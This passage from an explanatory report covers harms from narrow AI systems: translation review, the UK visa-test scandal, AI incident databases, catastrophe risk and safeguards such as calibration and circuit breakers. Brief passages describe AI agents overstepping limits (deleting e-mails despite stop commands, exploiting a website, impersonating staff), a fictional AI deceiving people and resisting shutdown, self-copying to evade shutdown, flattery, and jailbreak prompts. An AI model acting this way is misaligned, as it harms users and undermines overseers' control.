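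For dangerous errors, the result was reversed. When doctors checked a faulty translation of a patient's instructions for taking two antibiotics, 94% of those who saw a back-translation rejected the faulty version, compared with about 53% of those who saw a quality label. One reason for the difference was that the software labelled two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the original.

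Back-translation has weaknesses too. It can hide an error if the second translation happens to undo it, or add an error that the Chinese did not contain. Even with a back-translation, only 31% of doctors rejected a faulty translation of a warning to avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers. Doctors who saw quality labels were better at accepting good translations, so back-translation may have caught more errors partly by making doctors more suspicious of every translation. Such suspicion can keep good translations from patients who need them.

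These results allow a rough estimate of how many errors would get past a doctor. If a system translates $N$ sentences, a share $e$ of them contain a harmful error and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those, then

$$\text{errors that reach patients} = N \times e \times (1-d)$$

Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese carried a risk of significant harm. For the six sentences of at least moderate risk whose results they list individually, doctors detected the errors an average of 46% of the time with quality labels and 87% with back-translation. At these rates, 10,000 sentences would contain 800 potentially harmful errors, of which doctors would miss about 430 with quality labels and about 100 with back-translation.

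If errors are independent, a patient with 20 sentences of instructions would have about a 59% chance of at least one undetected harmful error with the labels, and 19% with back-translation. The real figures could be quite different, because the researchers chose these six sentences as examples to report. Doctors in a hospital would also see fewer errors than in the experiment, where almost half of the translations were bad, so they might check less carefully.

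### What museum visitors could and could not see

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 452 ordinary users visiting a language museum in Washington, who helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The second and third translations contained errors that the researchers had selected.

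In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation read "write letters and signs". She was describing a floor near a lift, but the translation wrongly suggested a wall of handwritten notes.

Only visitors with good Spanish detected every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes of meaning, and misleading translations often led them to the wrong picture. Visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice even awkward English, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument, but this finding is less certain because there were only 63 of them and each saw only one kind of error.

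Confidence did not fall significantly when the translation was wrong. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not check them and had no alternative, not because they firmly believed them. If so, this problem is different from automation bias, and warning people to be more sceptical will help little. Visitors who lost points through an error began comparing the two texts more, but this did not help those without good Spanish.

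The museum task was harmless, and the visitors who did it may have been unusually interested in language. But many people translate at work under similar conditions. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 British public service workers, a third of whom had used machine translation in their jobs. Few had formal training in it. The paper also describes an experiment in which back-translation made users more confident in their translations without improving the translations.

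### The English tests

In February 2014 a BBC documentary showed stand-ins taking spoken English tests for visa applicants in Britain. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then used voice recognition software to look for voices that appeared under more than one name. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners independently checked each match, and ETS confirmed only the 58% about which neither had any doubt.

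ETS then looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and reclassified some tests. In the end it called 58% of the British tests "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of a stand-in, and 39% "questionable". It cleared only 2,222 tests. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, cancelled the visas of people with invalid results.

A system that puts 97% of people under suspicion should worry its users, because a broken detector would produce the same result as nearly universal fraud. Suppose the software wrongly flagged 2% of honest tests, an error rate from an ETS trial on a similar exam that the Home Office's expert later used. It left 8,007 tests unflagged. Even if all of these were honest, they would be 98% of the honest tests, so there would be at most about 8,170 honest tests. The other 58,300, or 88% of all tests, would have to be fraudulent. Either cheating was that common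 or the software was much less accurate than in the trial.

ETS could have estimated the software's rate of false matches by running it on recordings of people known to have taken the test themselves. If 300 such recordings had produced no false matches, the rate would probably have been below 1%. ETS had no such control group and had never used the software on this test before.

Other evidence did point to mass fraud. ETS put only 14% of the tests taken abroad in the two suspicious categories, so the process did not flag everyone. The scores on suspicious British tests were unusually high. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had probably been widespread, but it also found 100 "invalid" speaking tests with scores too low for a student visa, which is odd if a paid stand-in took them.

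The two listeners rejected more than 24,000 matches, so they were a real check, but they gave less protection if they tended to make the same mistakes. An expert for the National Union of Students testified that human voice analysts at their best have an error rate of about 20%. If each listener independently confirmed 20% of false matches, both would confirm only 4% of them. But if short or noisy recordings misled both listeners, that figure could be close to 20%.

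Supervision failed more clearly at the Home Office. It sent five officials to the United States to examine the process, but none had expertise in voice recognition. They listened to a few recordings and relied on assurances from ETS. The Home Office did not commission an expert opinion until 2016, two years after it began cancelling visas. The expert estimated the share of wrongly accused people at well below 1%, but he did not know which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed. The Committee of Public Accounts' *English language tests for overseas students* (2019) concluded that cancelling visas before properly checking the evidence had led to injustice and hardship.

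By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left Britain, though some may have left for other reasons. Courts had heard about 12,500 appeals, and the people suspected of cheating had won about 40% of them. Many won on human rights grounds, so 40% is not the rate of false accusations. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it lost and found that the person had proved their innocence in 17% of them, while in another 57% the court had not found that cheating was proven.

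A parliamentary group called the evidence "unsafe" in 2019, according to *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022), a report from the legal news service EIN, but later rulings favoured the Home Office. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS): casework instructions* (2026) quotes a 2022 tribunal that found the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable".

Even a correct voice match does not prove that the candidate cheated. The Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Anor* (2024) describes a method in which candidates took the test in one room while stand-ins took it in another, and the centre sent only the stand-ins' recordings to ETS. An honest candidate might not have known about the substitution. The tribunal considered this possible but not necessarily probable, and again found that cheating had been widespread. If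 the tribunals are right, most of the accusations were correct, but the officials who acted on them in 2014 had no sound way of knowing that.

### When human review works

Cooperation between people and software can still be useful, despite the poor results with deliberately wrong suggestions. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. The trial measured how well radiologists and software did together, not how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

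The radiologists could examine the image themselves. Being able to check the original is probably the most important condition for useful review, and it also explains why the museum visitors with good Spanish did so well. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to do this needs other independent evidence, such as a back-translation or a colleague who reads the language.

It also helps reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar methods made people rely less on wrong AI advice, although people liked the most effective methods least. Where errors are rare, an employer can add known errors for reviewers to find. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss.

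Reviewers also need enough time for each case and the authority to reject the machine's answer without being penalised for the delay. A legal duty to provide human oversight does not by itself give them that time or authority. The emergency dispatchers who receive machine-translated texts have little time and usually cannot read the original, so a second dispatcher looking at the same screen would add almost no protection.

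## How large are these risks, and could a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

Nobody knows how many people narrow AI systems harm in a year. No authority records all the accidents, and few firms publish how often people use their systems. Researchers therefore rely largely on press reports. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit launched in November 2020.

### What the AI Incident Database contains

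Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review it before they add it. They file all reports of one event under a single "incident", an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber test cars that ran red lights as an example of a near miss. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

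The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,200 that October, according to the copies used in *From Incidents to Insights* and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By mid-November 2026 its numbering had passed 1,800. The count also depends on where the editors look, so its growth is poor evidence that AI became more dangerous in that time, though it may have. Most contributors have sent in one report, while a handful, led by current and former editors, have sent in hundreds.

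Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat clusters of entries in the database as a measure of how often harm occurs. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 108 in the three months to January, the period his earlier roundup covered. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, where reports of AI-made election videos had led Atherton to search the local press for older cases.

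An entry can also cover one harmed person or thousands. As Paeth and colleagues point out, a popular translation system can make the same mistake for many users, and most of those mistakes never get their own entry. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the entries concerned one person each, so a few others account for nearly all the conversations.

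### Six ways to do harm

The most careful attempt to explain these incidents is the October 2025 study by Hoffmann, already the source of the Starbucks and Arkansas cases. She wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that also published Arnold and Toner's brief. It divides harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional:

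| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Users turn an ordinary system to harmful ends | Trolls who report TikTok videos in large numbers so that moderation software removes them |
| Attacks on AI systems | Someone attacks the system itself | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules |
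| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches |
| Failure of human oversight | People do not catch or overrule a bad result | The British visa cancellations |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in a setting it does not suit | Chicago's gunfire detector |

Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had studied closely but had not chosen at random. She then tested them on a random sample of 200. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. If the sampling was fair, between about 38% and 51% of incidents in the whole database involved AI failure. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one. Some incidents involved several mechanisms, so the numbers add up to more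 than 200.

The 89 failures show that malfunction is still common in the recorded cases, while much of the public debate is about deliberate abuse. They include mistakes by chatbots as well as by narrow systems, so they do not measure the harm from narrow AI.

### Does harm grow with capability?

Hoffmann claims that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". If so, rules that apply only to the most powerful models would miss much of the danger. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), by contrast, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that failures would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to capability. They based this partly on a timeline in which they saw failures growing exponentially.

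Hoffmann's evidence for both claims is a series of cases in which single-purpose systems did serious damage. She did not measure the relationship between capability and harm, which would have required a capability score and a rate of harm for each system. Elsewhere in the study she makes the milder claim that a system's propensity to harm "is not always tied to its capabilities", and the cases support that well.

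A rate of harm requires a count of uses. Mengesha and colleagues write that raw incident counts mix up three things: how much people use a system, how often it does harm and how much of the harm gets reported. In symbols,

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded harms, $E$ the number of uses, $h$ the chance of harm per use and $r$ the share of harms that somebody reports. Suppose people use an old narrow translator a billion times and a new general-purpose model 50 million times. Each does harm 1,000 times, and the press reports 1% of the cases. Both systems get ten entries, although the new model is 20 times as harmful per use. Figures for $E$ do not exist or are not public for most kinds of AI harm.

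Older systems have also had more time to accumulate failures, and new failures enter the database late. One of the scams it added in mid-2026 is dated 2020. Comparing totals therefore makes new, more capable systems look safer than they are.

Press coverage, by contrast, favours dramatic stories about famous companies, so a chatbot that encourages violence gets more attention than a scheduling program that upsets shop workers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, which owns Google. Failures may also stop being news once a technology becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this growing underreporting heavily outweighs the extra reports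 produced by public interest in AI.

Even the choice of database greatly affects how many incidents are counted. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a news-based monitor that lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. By the monitor's count, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This could be because AI has become safer or because newspapers now write far more about AI companies' profits.

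Summaries of press reports can introduce errors. In the British visa scandal, the testing company finally called 97% of the English tests invalid or questionable. Hoffmann writes that voice recognition software flagged that share, but the software had flagged fewer.

The mix of cases has changed too. In 2021, Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the database for *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* and found some malicious intent in only 8 of its 92 incidents. In the mid-2026 batch, scams, political manipulation and sexual images made up 64 of 148 entries, while robots, vehicles and other physical systems made up 18. Cheap general-purpose tools for making fake videos probably explain much of this shift, so capability does seem to affect which harms occur, whatever its effect on the total.

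### Four kinds of loss that do not add up

For the four kinds of system in this report, the evidence is about different losses:

| Kind of system | Main loss | Clearest evidence of its size | What nobody has counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting readers | Wrong records, marks and doses | 7 of 61 exams with a changed grade, in a test | Patients who took a misread dose |
| Translation systems | Wrong advice and wrongful decisions | A few documented cases, such as the arrest in 2017 | Patients and asylum seekers whom a mistranslation harmed |
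| Trading programs | Money | More than $460 million in 45 minutes at Knight Capital | Losses of other investors |
| Robots | Injury and death | 41 deaths in the United States, 1992–2017 | Hours that people spend near robots |

Adding up these harms in dollars would be misleading. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years would come to about $530 million, only a little more than Knight lost in one morning. But much of Knight's loss was other traders' gain, whereas nobody gains from a worker's death. The total would also leave out handwriting readers almost entirely, because nobody has tracked how their mistakes affect patients or claimants.

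A total of the harm these systems cause would also leave out the harm they prevent. Robots take over some dangerous work, and a patient without a machine translation may have no translation at all. Net harm depends on what people would otherwise have done, which differs from one hospital or factory to the next.

### What the record cannot rule out

None of the accidents described so far was a catastrophe, if that means thousands of deaths or damage that takes a country years to repair. But this record mainly rules out very high risks. Even if the chance of a catastrophe from a narrow system had been 18% in each of the past fifteen years, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through all fifteen without one.

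A very unlikely catastrophe could still matter more than all the recorded accidents. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people averages ten deaths a year, about six times the yearly number of robot-related deaths in the United States. Nobody can estimate such a probability from a list of incidents, so the argument over catastrophe depends on how narrow systems could cause one. Few researchers combine this reasoning with the study of recorded harm. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified 95.4% of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety as disengaged from the other field.

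### The case that people set the limit

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compare the failures of narrow AI to computer break-ins, after which a firm that has lost data or money fixes the weakness and carries on. They rate both kinds of failure as about equally serious, or "moderate", whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might be one from which nobody could recover. Five years later, Williams and Yampolskiy added that current AI can do harm only with the power that people put directly in its control.

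Put together, the argument has five premises:

- A narrow system produces only one kind of output, such as text or motor commands.
- The output does damage only through the equipment, money or decisions that people connect to it.
- People can estimate beforehand the greatest damage that this connection allows.
- Accidents rarely do as much damage as that maximum.
- People can switch the system off, repair the damage and carry on.

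There is good evidence that a purpose-built system produces only the kind of output it was built to produce. A digit reader returns digits, even when the input is a coffee stain. A system may still use its surroundings in ways that nobody planned, as in a well-known case that Krakovna cites. Researchers ran a program to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a regular signal. The program instead arrived at a makeshift radio that picked up such a signal from nearby computers, though this gave the circuit no new power over anything.

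The claim about connections is true only if the people who act on a system's output count as connections, as they do in Williams and Yampolskiy's framework. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline includes an example from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The system controlled no weapons, but it was meant to alert officers when to prepare a nuclear response. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

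Williams and Yampolskiy estimate the greatest possible damage from a system by imagining that a malicious person has taken control of it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, they estimated a few hundred dollars of damage, since an attacker could knock over furniture or drive the machine down the stairs. They report in a footnote that one such robot became tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The harm was small, but it exceeded their estimate for one of the simplest robots on the market.

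The risks from larger systems are much harder to estimate. Williams and Yampolskiy consider a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear power plant. If the component fails but the backup cooling works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup also fails, the fault could destroy the reactor core, and if the containment building fails too, it could harm millions of people. The estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about the other safeguards, and in a tightly coupled plant one event may disable several of them.

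An estimate based on what a system might do can also miss the harm that results when it fails to act. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones can only send messages. In February 2023 it badly underestimated the first of the earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria. According to the BBC, about ten million people were close enough to receive the strongest warning, but the system sent it to only 469. Nobody knows how many of the dead would have had time to get out with a warning. The software didn't cause the deaths, but this may be the largest number of deaths that a better narrow system could have reduced.

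The Citigroup case supports the claim that accidents usually do less than the maximum possible damage, since the algorithm sold only a small fraction of the mistaken order. But other systems' reactions can add to the damage. The selling program in the flash crash controlled $4.1 billion of contracts, and the crash briefly cut the value of American shares by nearly $1 trillion. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list that crash as a failure of "complex AI" trading software, although the selling program followed a simple written rule.

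Society has recovered from every accident in this report, in most cases within days, although some of them killed people. The comparison with cybersecurity is therefore fair for narrow systems as a group, as long as nobody connects one to something that could do irreparable damage to a country. The harm a program can do depends on what it controls, so the same program could cause a catastrophe if an engineer connected it to a missile battery.

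### The case that a narrow system could be enough

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that skill in a single dangerous field can be enough for a disaster. Its main examples are new biological weapons, large cyberattacks and radioactive "dirty bombs". It says that some risks, such as losing control of AI, depend on general intelligence. AI has so far been much better at some tasks than at others, so the article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

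Chess programs have been excellent at one task for decades without being general, and there is some evidence that narrow systems can also be excellent at dangerous tasks. In 2022, researchers at an American drug discovery company reported an experiment with software that proposes new molecules. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, but the researchers changed it to seek them out. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers did not make any of them.

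That experiment was far from producing a weapon, because someone would still have to make, store and spread the substance, and the software does none of this. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* offers little evidence on how much a narrow model would help with those steps. All three of its main examples also require a person who wants to do harm, so they concern misuse, not accidents. Other examples are not narrow systems. For emotional manipulation, it cites GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that was unusually prone to flattering its users.

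An accident would have to become catastrophic in another way, most plausibly through a large network or a weapon. Markets are one such network, but the 2010 crash ended within an hour, and no trading program's error has yet caused a lasting financial crisis.

Power grid failures have come closer to mass harm. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software of an electricity company in Ohio stopped working, and its operators did not notice that they were losing power lines. Other lines took over the load until they were overloaded. Automatic switches then disconnected lines and power stations to protect them, which pushed more load onto the rest. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

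Each of those switches was a narrow device working as intended, so the blackout is good evidence that such devices can spread a failure across a continent's grid within minutes. No learned systems were involved, so it is not evidence about them. It remains a conjecture that a learned controller used by many grid operators could make the same mistake in many places at once, much like the trading model shared by the ten funds.

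A catastrophe caused by weapons requires the fewest additional assumptions. Williams and Yampolskiy write that a machine designed to kill is more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes an allegation that an AI-enabled targeting system played a part in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February.

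These cases show that weapon systems misidentify targets and that people do not always stop them. To cause a catastrophe, a mistake would also have to set off a war or involve a nuclear weapon. The closest example is the false alarm of 1983, which ended well because one officer distrusted the machine. Automation bias makes such distrust a weak safeguard, though one averted disaster is little evidence of how often a false alarm would lead to war.

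### Turry, the handwriting machine

The best-known story about a catastrophe from a narrow machine comes from Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), an essay on the website Wait But Why. Urban imagines Turry, a robot arm that writes greeting cards for a small company. Its makers have given it the goal of writing and testing as many cards as it can, as quickly as it can, while improving its work. Turry photographs each card, compares it with samples of real handwriting and improves its own program.

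Turry can also understand simple spoken commands. One day it asks for more examples of everyday language, and the engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead. Turry has worked out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain useful material, and it then turns the planet into a greeting card factory.

As long as Turry is narrow, the worst it can do is waste paper and ink. A card-writing machine that had the same goal but stayed narrow would only have collected some slang during its hour on the internet. Turry's goal stays the same throughout the story, but all the deaths come after it has learned to understand people, deceive them and design new technology.

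The story depends on two assumptions. The first is that a program could improve its handwriting until it became generally intelligent. No research on handwriting recognition suggests this. Developers normally finish training a recognition system before they release it, and the system cannot rewrite its own code. The second is that a very capable system would seek resources and try to stay switched on whatever its goal was, because both help with almost any goal. Krakovna expects such drives in sufficiently advanced AI by default. Researchers dispute how likely this is, but the argument concerns general systems, not handwriting machines.

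A handwriting machine is more likely to stop being narrow because its owner replaces the model with a general-purpose one. Such models already read documents and translate, and developers also use them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. In 2026, some of these agents went beyond what people had asked or allowed. In February, an agent reportedly tried to delete the e-mails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, despite commands to stop. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI published a report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, on three events involving agents that an outside firm was testing. The agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website and, according to the database, had also impersonated its staff. Epoch had not approved the first event or known about it in advance. The people who set up the test may be partly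 to blame, but a postcode reader could not have done any of this, even with a poor setup.

### Are narrow tools the safer choice?

Some researchers conclude that developers should build narrow tools wherever they can. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed developing AI as a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the user, who decides whether to follow it. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a collection of specialised services could do most of what people want from a general machine. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most dangerous systems are those that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends tools that lack at least one of the three.

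Narrow tools are easier to test and contain than general-purpose systems. Engineers can test a digit reader on the kind of input it will receive and list every output it can give, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do with a browser. Krakovna warns that a general system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers and become very hard to shut down. A digit reader can't copy itself and has no goal that copying would serve.

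Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied to Karnofsky that showing people a plan does not make it safe if they cannot understand its consequences. The doctors who could not judge a Chinese translation had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2016 that competition will push firms to remove the human approval step, because a tool that waits for approval is slower than an agent that acts. Trading firms removed that step long ago. Firms also face pressure to give up narrow models when general ones work better, as shown by Google's decision to move its translation app to a general-purpose model.

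Preferring narrow tools would not prevent most of the accidents in this report, because narrow systems caused them. It could even cause more errors. In the study of Chinese-to-Japanese translation in clinics, interpreters rated GPT-4o far above Google Translate, although the test favoured GPT-4o. A hospital that chose the less accurate system because it was narrow would accept more mistranslations today to avoid a danger that a translation model poses only if someone also gives it the means to act.

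## What makes these systems safer?

Some safeguards work only if the AI component gets something right. For example, sending doubtful pages to a clerk helps only if the document reader assigns low confidence to its misreadings. Other safeguards, such as a fence around a robot arm, limit the damage whatever the component does. The difference matters because an input that causes a system to make errors often disrupts its self-checks too. An organisation can also restrict where it uses a system, or make it easier for people to report and correct mistakes.

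### Testing on rare and costly cases

An average error rate can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a hospital's instructions contain "do not", and a translation system drops the "not" in a tenth of them. A test on 1,000 random sentences will include about ten such sentences, and the system has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. If the hospital instead tests 300 sentences that contain "do not", it will find about 30 errors.

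Testing each group of users separately can also expose errors, and there is good evidence that it helps. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies not in the first test still had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for these women, so general progress in the technology probably does not explain the improvement.

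Collecting and labelling the cases takes the most work. A hospital that serves patients in twenty languages needs twenty test sets and people qualified to grade them. Testers also cannot collect cases they have not thought of, though a program can search for some of them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes an experiment in which researchers chose disturbances to make a simulated learning agent fail. They found failures that random disturbances would hardly ever have produced, but such a search covers only the situations the simulator can create.

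### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system could reject any input that differs too much from its training data. The simplest method is to flag inputs that the system classifies with low confidence, but neural networks can assign high confidence to meaningless inputs. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues generated images that looked like noise to people, and a digit reader typically classified them as digits with over 99% confidence. Another method is to train a second model to estimate how typical an image is of the training data. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photos of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the animal and vehicle photos.

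Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 pages are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar pages and 5% of the ordinary ones. It will flag nine unfamiliar pages and about 500 ordinary ones, and the clerks who check the flagged pages may soon stop looking carefully.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are not reassuring. Some models invented text for unreadable passages in the Uruguayan archives and for blank fields on the Indian prescriptions. Those tests used real documents, but the systems tested were not in daily use.

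Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo says that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights in one day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The cars could recognise the unusual situation, but the company did not have enough staff to answer every request when the same event affected all of them.

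### Calibration and abstention

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A calibrated handwriting recognition system correctly reads 90% of the forms for which it reports 90% confidence. A calibrated system can still be inaccurate. For example, a system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which forms to check.

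In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that neural networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that a simple correction worked well. A network computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The correction divides every score by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two answers have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the better one is 98% with $T = 1$ and 88% with $T = 2$, but the order of the answers stays the same. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of held-out examples. On one standard image test, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about 1. The correction takes very little computation, but developers fit it to familiar data. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that even after this correction, calibration got worse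 as images became less like the training data.

A system with calibrated confidence can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the decision to a person. Suppose a calibrated handwriting reader processes 10,000 forms. Its confidence is 99.5% on 7,000 of them, 95% on 2,000, 80% on 800 and 50% on 200. The clerks who read the forms it declines misread 2% of them.

| Forms that go to clerks | Number | Machine's errors | Clerks' errors | Total errors |
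|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 395 | 0 | 395 |
| Confidence below 60% | 200 | 295 | 4 | 299 |
| Confidence below 90% | 1,000 | 135 | 20 | 155 |
| Confidence below 99% | 3,000 | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The first 200 checks prevent 96 errors, or about one for every two forms checked. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% takes another 2,000 checks and prevents 60 more errors, or one for every 33 forms checked. Sending all the forms to clerks makes the result worse, because the machine reads the easy ones more accurately than the clerks do.

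Post offices have used abstention on a large scale. In the late 1990s the US Postal Service had 55 centres where people read images of addresses that its machines could not read, and it has closed nearly all of them as the machines improved. This shows that abstention is practical, although misdirected mail does only mild harm.

Abstention fails when the system is confidently wrong. If 500 of the 7,000 high-confidence forms contain barred sevens and the reader gets half of those forms wrong, it will make about 250 extra errors, and only the "All" threshold in the table would send them to a clerk. The clerks must also be able to judge the cases they get.

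### Order limits and kill switches

A trading firm can limit the size of each order, its total position and its daily loss. A separate program checks each order against these limits and rejects any that would exceed them, so the limits work even if the trading program's forecast is badly wrong. A kill switch cancels all open orders and blocks new ones, automatically or when a person presses it.

Knight Capital's accident shows how much loss a working limit can prevent. Knight's router built up unwanted positions at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million account limit would have stopped trading within about a second if Knight had connected it to the router. At Citigroup, the limits that traders could not override blocked more than half of the mistaken basket.

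Such limits are cheap, though staff have to approve genuine orders that exceed them. A common failure is that someone loosens a limit for a good reason and never tightens it again, as Citigroup did during the pandemic. A kill switch cannot undo trades, so a firm that presses it may be left with half of a deal, such as shares it has bought without the matching sale meant to protect it from a fall in price. One firm's limits also cannot prevent many firms from selling at once. In the earlier example of ten funds with the same model, each sale of €10 million could be well within its fund's limits.

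### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

A market circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far, whether the cause is faulty programs or frightened investors. The halt gives people time to find errors and buyers time to return. The E-mini price began to recover after the five-second pause of 6 May 2010, but one recovery is weak evidence that pauses work. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, circuit breakers are triggered so rarely that researchers have had to rely on theoretical models, with mixed results.

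One drawback is that investors cannot trade during a halt, and selling early to avoid being stuck can bring the halt closer. Suppose a market closes for the day after a 7% fall and is already down 6%. An investor who needs cash today estimates a 40% chance of a halt, which would cost her 3% of her money. Her expected loss from waiting is 1.2%, so she will accept a price up to 1.2% lower to sell immediately. Her sale pushes the market closer to the limit and gives other investors more reason to sell.

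Economists call this the magnet effect. In a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), volatility and trading both rose sharply as the price approached the limit. The paper's analysis of market data supports the model's predictions. A breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much serves to share risk.

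The best-known real case is China's. In January 2016 the country introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after the main share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day after 7%. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was only two percentage points from the second. The market reached both levels on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* also found evidence of the magnet effect, but another analysis of the same four days found none.

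Price limits on individual shares can create a similar problem. According to VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, large Chinese investors pushed shares up to their daily limit and sold them at a profit the next day.

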